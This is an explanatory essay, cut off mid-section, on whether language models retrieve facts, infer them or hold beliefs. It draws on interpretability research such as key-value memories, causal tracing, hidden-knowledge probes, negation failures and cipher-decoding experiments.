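# Do Language Models Recall Information or Hold Beliefs?

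## What is the difference between recalling a likely answer, working one out, and believing it?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions one after another. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on language models. When a user asks for the capital of a country, the assistant usually replies as a well-informed person would, but researchers disagree about how significant this similarity is. The program may have stored the city's name with the country's and retrieved it, or it may have derived the answer from other facts. In either case, one can still ask whether the program believes the answer, as a person believes that Paris is the capital of France.

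### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign 0.7 to "Canberra" and 0.2 to "Sydney" (invented figures) and spread the remaining 0.1 over thousands of other tokens. A sampling step then picks one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text until the reply ends.

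A setting called the temperature controls how likely the program is to pick a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the model in the example would write "Sydney" in about one reply in five. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, but the reply still depends on the exact wording of the prompt, the text the user supplies. The blog post *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* describes a case in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gives the correct height of a Queensland mountain every time at temperature 0, yet a slight change in the prompt can make it give a wrong height every time.

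The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its neural network. During training, developers run text through the network and adjust the weights a little at a time to make the token that came next in the text more probable. This first stage, pretraining, often covers trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on a smaller set of texts, such as sample conversations (finetuning), and use human rankings of its replies to favour helpful and honest ones.

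The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) argue in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that it is a mistake to conclude that a language model cannot reason or believe because it only predicts tokens. They call this the redescription fallacy. They point out that later training optimises the model for things other than prediction, and that the objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does. Their argument gives no reason to think that any particular answer came from reasoning, and they argue that finding out requires studying the trained model.

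A trained model can get the name of a capital from its weights or from its context. The weights hold what it learned in training. The context is the text the model is reading at that moment, including the user's question and any documents in the prompt. For example, LLMpedia is an encyclopedia that language models write without looking anything up. Its article *Canberra*, written by the model Llama 3.3-70B, opens by correctly naming the city as Australia's capital, and that name came from the weights. Information in the weights carries over from one conversation to the next, while information in the context is available only as long as the text remains there.

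The answer a model recalls can conflict with one given in the prompt, and *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment that creates this conflict on purpose. The prompt first states a false capital, for instance that the capital of Poland is London, and then asks for the capital of Poland. The experiment used 62,992 such pairings from 248 countries and their capitals, and the models gave either the real capital or the one stated in the prompt at least 80% of the time. Neither reply is plainly a mistake, since the prompt leaves open whether the user wants the real capital or wants the model to go along with the premise. A reply of "London" therefore shows that the model drew on the prompt, but not that it takes London to be the capital of Poland.

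### The capital of Australia

Australia's capital is a convenient test case because the most familiar answer is wrong. Sydney is the country's largest city and the one mentioned most often in ordinary writing about it, but the capital is Canberra, a much smaller inland city.

Retrieval, or recall, means producing stored information in response to a cue, without deriving it from other information. Psychologists have long explained much of human thought this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, two mental states are associated because of something in a creature's past, and bringing one to mind then tends to activate the other. If the cue is little more than "Australia" and "city", the name that comes back is likely to be Sydney. But "capital of Australia" also stands next to "Canberra" in a great many reference works, and a model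 that has picked up this narrower association will retrieve the right name. Retrieval can thus produce a true answer as easily as a false one. (Engineers also use the word for searching a set of documents and pasting the results into the prompt, which is a different thing.)

Inference means deriving a claim from other claims by steps that preserve truth. It relies on entailment, and one claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, Section 125 of the Australian Constitution, as published on the Parliamentary Education Office's site, requires the seat of government to be in New South Wales and at least one hundred miles from Sydney. If Parliament obeyed this rule, and a country's capital is its seat of government, then Sydney is not the capital, because no city is a hundred miles from itself. Parliament met in Melbourne until the permanent seat was ready,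 but Melbourne is not the capital either, because it is in Victoria.

Someone who knew only section 125 of the Australian Constitution could rule out Sydney as the capital but couldn't work out that it is Canberra, because the Constitution left the site open. The Australian government's page on the *Commonwealth of Australia Constitution Act 1900 (UK)* describes nine years of quarrelling over the site. Sydney interests wanted it as near as possible to the hundred-mile minimum from Sydney, and Victorian interests wanted it as far beyond that as possible. The Seat of Government Act 1908 specified the site.

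This is an inference because the steps do not depend on the names in them. Anything at least a hundred miles from X is not X, whether X is Sydney or Samarkand. Millière and Buckner borrow a similar distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Their example of a transition that depends on its particular content is a model that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". The rule "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", by contrast, works the same way for any P and Q.

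Written-out steps don't prove that a model inferred its answer either. Many recent models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reproduces one that a small model wrote when asked which city the Sydney Opera House is in, a question that contains its own answer. The model's text runs through several Australian cities, describes Sydney as "the capital" (which would be true if it meant the capital of New South Wales, but the passage doesn't make this clear), doubts that the Opera House is there and settles on Petersham. The passage is laid out like reasoning, but it reads more like a string of associations, and none of its steps supports the conclusion.

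Believing an answer is different from recalling it or working it out. In the broadest philosophical sense, to believe something is to take it to be true, which is more than being ready to say it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes belief as typically disposing a person to act as if the claim were true. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia will say so when asked, but she will also send a friend who wants to watch Parliament sit to Canberra rather than Sydney, look there first for a foreign embassy, and be surprised by a guidebook that calls Sydney the capital. She may never have put any of this into words before.

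A model can answer a question correctly and still get related facts wrong. The appendix to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, after further training that rewarded it for text to which a second model assigned high probability. Asked for Australia's capital, it correctly answered Canberra, but then wrongly described Canberra as the country's largest city, on the northern coast, with more than three million people. A version of the same model with ordinary conversational training stopped after the first, correct sentence.

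The errors in the rest of the reply don't rule out a belief, since a person can believe that Canberra is the capital and be badly wrong about its size and position. They do suggest that the model associated little else with "Canberra" and filled the gap with things that are often true of capitals. A system this small is a poor guide to today's large models, but its reply shows why a single right answer is weak evidence of belief.

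Some researchers already say that models "believe" things, in a deliberately limited sense. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) use the word to mean that a model behaves as if a fact were true. They place a false statement in a marked field of the prompt and check whether the model relies on it in related tasks, such as debugging code whose correct fix depends on the fact. A reply that names the prompt as the source of the fact counts as a failure. By this measure, the original model, Qwen3-8B, believed the statement in 9% of replies to simple questions, compared with 86% after finetuning on documents about ten thousand other false facts.

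Excluding replies that cite the prompt matters a lot here, because when the original model went along with a false statement, it nearly always mentioned where the statement came from, as a person does when passing on a claim without vouching for it. Sutradhar and Roger concede that behavioural tests cannot distinguish a model that believes the statement from one that has learned to follow whatever the field contains.

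### Propositions, credence and coherence

The object of a belief is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and its German translation express the same proposition. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens at a particular place in a text, so it is risky to read those probabilities as degrees of belief.

A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The probability a model gives to the next token is different, because it also depends on the wording of the preceding text. A model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 after one sentence, but after "Many tourists wrongly assume that the capital of Australia is", a well-informed model should give "Sydney" a high probability. Millière and Buckner report a stronger claim, argued by Keeling and Street, that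 there is no reliable way to get from the probability of a token to a credence in a proposition.

A model is consistent if it gives the same answer to a question when the wording or setting changes. If it answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, it should also answer "Canberra" to a paraphrase such as "Which city is Australia's seat of government?" A model is coherent if its answers to different questions fit together. A model that answers "Canberra" but also answers yes to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" is incoherent, since Australia has only one capital. So is a model that assigns a credence of 0.9 to Canberra being the capital and 0.4 to Sydney, because the two cannot both be true and their credences should not add up to more than 1.

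Consistency and coherence do not guarantee truth. A model might name Sydney as Australia's capital however the question was phrased, and direct every visitor to Parliament there. It would be wrong, but on most accounts it would be a better candidate for having a belief about the capital than a model that wavered between Sydney and Canberra.

### Process and status

A model can produce an answer by recalling it, working it out, or some mixture of the two. Whether the state behind the answer counts as a belief is a separate question. Critics of language models often confuse these two questions when they object that a model does not believe what it writes because it is only repeating what it absorbed in training.

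People mostly believe what they have absorbed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then mentions it to their daughter when a video about molluscs brings it back to mind. Kai recalls the fact rather than working it out, but still believes it, and believed it in the days between. Philosophers call a belief that is not currently in mind a standing belief. Almost everyone who believes that Canberra is Australia's capital also absorbed the fact, since few of them have read section 125 of the Australian Constitution.

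An automated theorem prover is the opposite case. It applies rules of logic to a set of premises until it reaches the statement its user wants to prove. Given the premises about section 125, it will derive that Sydney is not the capital, by steps as valid as any human's. Given the premises that Canberra is a capital and that every capital is on the Moon, it will just as readily derive that Canberra is on the Moon. The program doesn't seem to believe anything about Australia in either case.

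On some theories of belief, a machine can work out an answer without believing it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the classic literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only in a derivative sense, or on theories that put great weight on dispositions to behave. People also infer without believing, as when a mathematician assumes the opposite of a theorem to derive a contradiction from it.

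Whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out is a separate question from whether it believes the answer, but the two are connected. Many philosophers hold that a belief must be available as a premise, so that whoever has it will tend to draw conclusions from it when they matter. On this view, a model could retrieve "Canberra" as Australia's capital by association alone and still meet one condition of belief, provided that it then used that fact when giving advice about embassies and answering questions about Sydney.

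Whether inference requires belief depends on how inference is defined. Millière and Buckner cite Paul Boghossian's condition that a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. If that is right, a system without attitudes such as belief cannot infer, including a theorem prover, and we would have to settle whether a model has beliefs before we could say whether it infers. Other accounts require only a generalisable procedure that does more than reproduce learned input-output pairs, and the stricter of them add that its rules must preserve truth. Experimenters can test whether a model meets these requirements without first agreeing on a theory of belief.

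## How does a language model store a fact and get it out again?

A database usually stores a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). To retrieve the fact, a user supplies the subject and the relation, and the database returns the object. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested whether language models could do the same. Their test, called LAMA (Language Model Analysis), turned triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked whether a model ranked the right word above every other word on a list of about 21,000.

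The best model was BERT-large, a network that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it. On about 34,000 facts from the public database Wikidata, it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. A conventional program that extracted facts from Wikipedia sentences, with generous help from the researchers, managed 33.8%. BERT-large's result was impressive for a model that nobody had trained for the task, but always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22%.

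The scores also varied a lot by relation. BERT-large got 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", and 24.3% on many-to-many relations, where a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", it gave Rome and Florence almost the same probability, and Naples, Milan and Bologna slightly lower ones. Florence is correct, but a model could produce this list if it had inferred from the name that Conti was Italian and had stored little else about him.

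Petroni and colleagues argued that their scores were a lower bound, because a differently worded sentence might draw out a fact that theirs had missed. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "Obama is a ___ by profession", which may work less well than "Obama worked as a ___". Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT might only have learned which names tend to occur together, without understanding the sentences. The answers alone can't settle this, so later researchers looked inside the network.

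### Keys and values

Like BERT, most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

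The feed-forward parts hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work as a memory. Leaving out a constant term, each one computes

FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = max(0, x · kᵢ)

Here x is the vector arriving at one position, and each kᵢ (a key) and vᵢ (a value) is a row of weights learned in training. The better x fits the pattern that kᵢ responds to, the larger the product x · kᵢ and the more of vᵢ the layer adds to its output. In the paper's illustration, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends with "a", and the matching value favours "while" as the next word.

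To find out what activates the keys, the researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every sampled key. The patterns mostly concerned wording in the lower layers, such as text ending in "substitutes", and topics in the upper layers, such as television shows.

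These patterns are much looser than database entries, and a single memory seldom determines the next word. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any individual memory. In the best layers, only 3.5% of values had a top-ranked token that matched the next word in the text that most strongly activated their key. This is thousands of times more often than chance but still rare. What a model stores about Australia is therefore probably spread over many memories that together raise the probability of "Canberra".

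The idea has held up fairly well. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared these memories with the output of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split a model's activity into separate, meaningful components. The model's own memories were almost as easy to interpret.

### Finding where a fact is

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing to find which parts of a network matter for a particular fact. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes the method as three runs of the same prompt, such as "Australia's capital city is". In the clean run, the researchers record the network's internal activity and the probability it gives to "Canberra". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens for "Australia", which normally makes "Canberra"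 less likely. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore the activity recorded in the clean run at one token in one layer.

If the probability of "Canberra" recovers, the activity at that place carries information necessary for the answer. Testing every token and layer this way produces a map of where that information is. Repeating the test with the feed-forward outputs held at their corrupted values shows how much of the recovery depends on them and how much on attention.

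The maps pointed to the feed-forward parts of the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues then rewrote facts by changing the weights at various places, and the changes worked best at the same token and in the middle layers. They took this as confirmation that the feed-forward parts there store the facts. The tracing alone doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Restoring the activity at one place brings the answer back only because all the later layers still process it, so the test shows that the place matters but not that the whole fact is stored there.

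Later results differ by type of model, so the claim that transformers keep their facts in feed-forward layers is too general. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated the tracing on a two-layer toy model and found that the first feed-forward layer mattered more than the second, in line with the original finding. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early feed-forward layers in models built like GPT. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen family, it found factual associations concentrated more in the attention parts.

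### From "Australia" to "Canberra"

Knowing where a fact is stored doesn't explain how the model retrieves it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps. The model enriches its representation of the subject, carries the relation forward to the position where it will predict the answer, and extracts the requested attribute there.

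The order makes sense for a program that reads from left to right. In "Australia's capital city is", the model processes "Australia" before it reaches "capital", so it can't yet tell which fact it will need. But it can add a range of information associated with Australia to the vector for that word, and a later step can pick out the capital once the relation is known. On this account, a transformer gathers information about the subject and then selects from it, whereas a database would match the subject and relation together and return one entry. This is still retrieval, not inference, and answering a question that requires chaining two facts together takes more than this process.

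### Naming a banana's colour and checking it

A user might ask a model what colour a banana is, or whether it is true that bananas are yellow. One would expect the model to answer both questions from a single stored fact, and Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) began with roughly that expectation in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They work at Anthropic and studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. When asked to reply yes or no, the model answers "Yes" to the claim that the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" to the claim that it is red.

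The researchers found two groups of attention heads, the units inside an attention part that determine which positions in the text to draw information from. Concordance heads become active when "banana" appears with "yellow" and push the model towards "Yes", while discordance heads become active when "banana" appears with "red" and push it towards "No". The researchers had expected the model to first work out that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the colour in the claim, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

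To test this, the researchers kept "yellow" in the prompt, but weakened the internal signal for yellow and strengthened the one for red in the input to these heads. The answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Turning a "No" into a "Yes" took a stronger push, perhaps because several heads have to produce the same result before the model answers "Yes". The same heads respond to arithmetic claims such as 18 + 5 = 23, where the model again didn't seem to compute the sum first. People do something similar when they reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 at a glance.

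The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports the finding in stronger terms, citing an article in MIT Technology Review. It says that Claude uses different, unconnected mechanisms to know that bananas are yellow and to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. It quotes Josh Batson, a co-author of the paper by Kamath and colleagues, who compares asking what a model really thinks to asking why a book praises pizza on page 5 and pasta on page 17.

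The press story probably refers to the banana experiment, but the paper's conclusion is narrower. Kamath and colleagues conclude that there are distinct mechanisms for validating and computing an answer. They don't say that the mechanisms are unconnected, and the checking heads they found respond to the model's own representations of bananas and colours, which other parts of the network could also use. Even the narrower conclusion means that the two tasks can fail separately, so a model could name the right colour and still accept a wrong one.

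### Not stored, or stored but out of reach

When a model gives a wrong answer, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be stored there but not brought out by the question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call the second case hidden knowledge and propose a way to measure it. They take a set of right and wrong answers to a question and score each one using information from the model. The model's knowledge of the fact is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. For example, if the question asks for the capital of Australia, and Canberra scores above Melbourne and Perth but below Sydney, the model's knowledge is two out of three, or about 0.67.

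The researchers compared several ways of scoring answers. Some used only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. Another used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the probe ranks answers better than any score based on token probabilities, the model has hidden knowledge.

They tried this on three fairly small models with about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. The probe did better for all three models, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The researchers trained the probe on different facts, so it can't have memorised the answers. It could still have learned a shortcut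 that tends to separate right answers from wrong ones in these four relations, which is a general difficulty with probes.

A method that needs no access to a model's internals has produced similar results for larger models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. Two questions followed the direction of the text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

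GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they didn't write out their reasoning. Among Google's Gemma models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion, and failures of recall made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. The definitions can't explain the difference between common and rare facts, though. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the common ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

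### Reasoning as a way to remember

Calderon and colleagues also found that when the models optimised for reasoning could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. It is a little odd that reasoning helps, because questions like the one about Oasis don't have any steps to reason through.

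In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, rose from 20.6% with no reasoning to 26.2%. Since the repeated sentence contains no information, the gain must come from the additional computation over the extra tokens. Adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens gave no further gain, and filler never did as well as real reasoning.

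The content of the reasoning helps too. The model gave the wrong answer without reasoning when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers took the facts from that reasoning, removed the one that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with its reasoning switched off, and it answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

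The names of the nine earlier kings cue the model to recall the tenth, but they don't entail who he was. Someone might recite the alphabet in the same way to remember which letter follows Q. So a chain of thought can lead to the right answer without being an inference, even when every statement in it is true and relevant. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, make the same point and add that reasoning used for recall need not make sense to a human reader. They found that, by default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could, and that further training with rewards for correct answers improves their recall.

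Because the model supplies its own cues, a false cue can lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a search engine to check the facts in the model's reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the checked facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when they compared different attempts at the same question.

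Recalling a fact doesn't guarantee that a model can build on it. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) finetuned eleven models on made-up relations that depended on real ones. For example, every place in Europe might have a crab as its emblem in a fictional novel, and every place in Asia a zebra. The models saw the emblems of some places, including Paris, but not the rule, and then had to give the emblem of a place they hadn't seen one for, such as Munich. How well a model did depended less on whether it could recall the real facts than on how easily a probe could read them from its internal representation of the places. Within each model, the correlation between the probe's success and the model's was 0.87 to 0.92 across 70 relations, and still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for recall, the number of answers and examples,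 and how often the subjects appear in training text.

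## Do models give the likely wording instead of the right answer?

A model that retrieves by association will sometimes answer with words that often appear with a question but don't answer it correctly, such as "Sydney" for Australia's capital. Ordinary factual questions rarely reveal this, because the right answer is usually also the most likely wording. Researchers have therefore written questions where the two differ, for example by adding the word "not".

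### Negated questions and misleading hints

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, negated the gap-filling sentences from Petroni and colleagues, so that "Birds can ___" became "Birds cannot ___". A word that correctly fills the first gap is wrong in the second, but BERT-large filled both with "fly". It ranked the same word first in both versions for 45% of about 20,000 facts in many-to-one relations, and a version of another model, ELMo, did so for 89%.

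These percentages are a rough guide because they cover all the facts, including those the model got wrong to begin with. If a model wrongly gives Rome as a composer's birthplace, it is correct when it also says that he was not born in Rome.

Kassner and Schütze also put a misleading word in front of sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", the model filled the gap with "talk". Over about 7,000 facts, BERT-large lost 22% of its right answers when the word was chosen at random and 60% when it was a wrong answer the model had already ranked highly. The loss was still 41% when twenty neutral sentences such as "Good to know." separated that wrong answer from the sentence to be completed. They concluded that the models were doing something closer to shallow pattern matching than to recalling facts. However, when they finetuned a BERT model to classify sentences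 about an artificial set of facts as true or false, it classified unseen negated sentences perfectly, so BERT could learn what "not" does even though filling gaps in text hadn't taught it.

BERT is tiny compared with today's models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight more recent models, counting only questions that a model had first answered correctly. They then added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is a good answer. The models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

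The question is strange, and a person who heard it might assume a slip of the tongue and answer "Madrid". That could account for some of the repetition. It less obviously explains another of their results, that models repeated an answer more often when they had given it a higher probability, because someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital should find it easier to name a city that isn't.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked inside six models to find out why they mishandle negation. They used 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a ___" and the same sentence with "not", and checked which of two candidate words the model preferred. The models chose correctly 92–97% of the time without the negation and 45–58% of the time with it, which is about chance. But in at least 95% of the pairs, adding the negation did increase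 the model's preference for the right word relative to the wrong one.

The models had therefore registered the "not", and something later in the network was overriding it. Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to attention heads in the later layers that boost words associated with the negated one, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". When they blocked attention to the rest of the prompt in the later layers, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to 64–69%. Yoon and colleagues give a somewhat different explanation, in which a model handles "not" by weakening its retrieval of "Madrid" and strengthening a stock alternative such as "Paris", and fails when the weakening is too slight. Neither mechanism looks much like the reasoning of a person who rules out Madrid because they know it is the capital.

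### Names that appear together

If models rely on association, that should also affect which facts they get right. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models are more accurate on facts that appear more often in their training text, and that the predictions of BERT-like models follow how often the answer occurs alongside the words in the prompt. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined OLMo, an open model, at six points during training and found that it was more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in the training text. This link emerged early and grew stronger. Calderon and colleagues found a gap between Gemini-3-Pro's recall of common and rare facts, which suggests that frequency still matters in much larger models.

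None of this shows that models lack knowledge, since people also remember best what they have met most often. Correlations are also hard to interpret. Paris and France appear together often partly because Paris is the capital, so a model that had learned the fact would give the same answer as one that had learned only which names go together. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) proposed a causal diagram to separate these possibilities. It distinguishes predictions that match the fact in the text from those that match the name most often found near the subject, or the name most often found in that kind of sentence.

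Another way to separate likely wording from the right answer is to control what the model reads. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) describes finetuning models on two kinds of text. In one, the two names in a fact appear together, as "Paris" and "France" normally do. In the other, the text only implies the fact, and "London" and "Rome" appear near "France" as often as "Paris" does. Models readily learned from the first kind that the names go together, but the second kind was better at teaching the fact itself. A language model can evidently learn more than which words appear together, but reading a plain statement of a fact doesn't guarantee that it will.

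### Ciphers and likely sentences

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that models' tendency to predict likely text affects their answers even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How" becomes "Ipx". Decoding takes some care but no judgement, since each letter has only one solution.

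The researchers took a hundred ordinary sentences from a news site and made a less likely version of each by swapping in unexpected words of the same length and shuffling the order. When each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the jumbled ones. When asked to reverse a list of words, it got 97% right if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was a jumbled one.

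GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent sentences. For example, it decoded one message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

GPT-4 also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. It decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, which Julius Caesar used and writers on ciphers often mention, but only 2% with a shift of two. A person who could decode the other two would have no trouble with a shift of two. GPT-4 also sorted words into alphabetical order 80% of the time but into reverse order only 32% of the time. Sorting backwards is not hard in itself, since GPT-4 scored 82% on sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, which web pages mention about equally often.

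McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule, which for a given input says that

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) is the prior, the probability of the output before the input is known. P(input | output) is the likelihood, which measures how well the output fits the input. In a cipher, the likelihood of every wrong answer should be zero, so the prior should make no difference. But a network that estimates the likelihood imperfectly will give some wrong answers a small likelihood, and a high prior can then make up for the poor fit.

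In an invented example, the correct decoding is an odd sentence with a prior of 0.001, and it fits the coded message perfectly, so its likelihood is 1.0. A common but wrong sentence has a prior of 0.1 but fits badly, with a likelihood of 0.05. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.001 for the correct sentence and 0.005 for the wrong one. If these are the only candidates, the wrong sentence has a probability of 0.005/0.006, or about 83%. If the network got better at checking the fit and the wrong sentence's likelihood fell to 0.001, its product would fall to 0.0001. The correct sentence would then have a probability of about 91%, so the priors, though unchanged, would affect the result much less.

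McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that carries out this multiplication, not that the model does so itself. One finding fits the idea that an answer's popularity has its own effect on a model's internal structure. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), researchers could estimate from that structure how often an object's name had appeared in training, but could barely estimate how often it had appeared with a particular subject.

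Relying on a prior can be rational. Someone reading a smudged postcard assumes that the sender wrote a sensible sentence, and is right more often as a result. This partly justifies GPT-4's behaviour on the ciphers, because its decoding is unreliable and leaning towards sensible sentences improves its score on the kind of message people really send. The argument is weaker for factual questions. There the relevant prior is how likely a claim is to be true, and the frequency of a name in text is poor evidence of that, just as how often writers mention Sydney has little to do with where Australia's Parliament sits.

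McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to write a chain of thought before answering. It beat the earlier models on most tasks and did about as well on the rare tasks as on the common ones. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% on the least likely sentences to 92% on the most likely, and the gap between common and rare tasks reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having it sort words that all begin with "i". On some rare tasks, o1-preview also used far more reasoning tokens than on the common versions, even when it scored the same on both.

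These results are now two years old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the tests on the leading reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which tests a way of generating instructions for models, reports that its method helps most on the less common shifts, but it used models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which newer ones have surpassed. A model that can run code could avoid the problem, because a program shifts each letter in the same way however unusual the sentence is.

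### Why the probability of a string is not a credence

In the Bayesian account, P(output) is the probability of a particular sequence of words. A credence applies to a proposition, whose probability is split among its many possible wordings.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives a probability of 0.30 to the reply "Sydney", 0.25 to "Canberra", 0.20 to "It's Canberra", 0.15 to "The capital is Canberra" and 0.10 to other replies (the figures are again invented). "Sydney" is the most likely single reply, but the three replies that name Canberra have a combined probability of 0.60. So 0.25 is not the model's credence that Canberra is the capital, and a program that always chose the most likely whole reply would choose the wrong city.

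Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings gives a better number, but the total is only the probability that the model will write a reply naming Canberra, and that varies with the preceding text. Style also affects a string's probability without affecting its truth. "Australia has Canberra for its capital" means the same as "Canberra is Australia's capital", but a model will give it a much lower probability because it is clumsy.

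Kassner and Schütze found a version of this problem in BERT. No probability threshold separated its valid answers from its invalid ones. BERT-large even gave "Plato" a higher probability after "Platonism is not named after" than after "Platonism is named after". If these probabilities were credences, the model would have been more confident of the denial than of the fact.

### Believable conclusions

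Likelihood can also affect how a model judges an argument. An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. But people tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reject valid arguments with unbelievable ones, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

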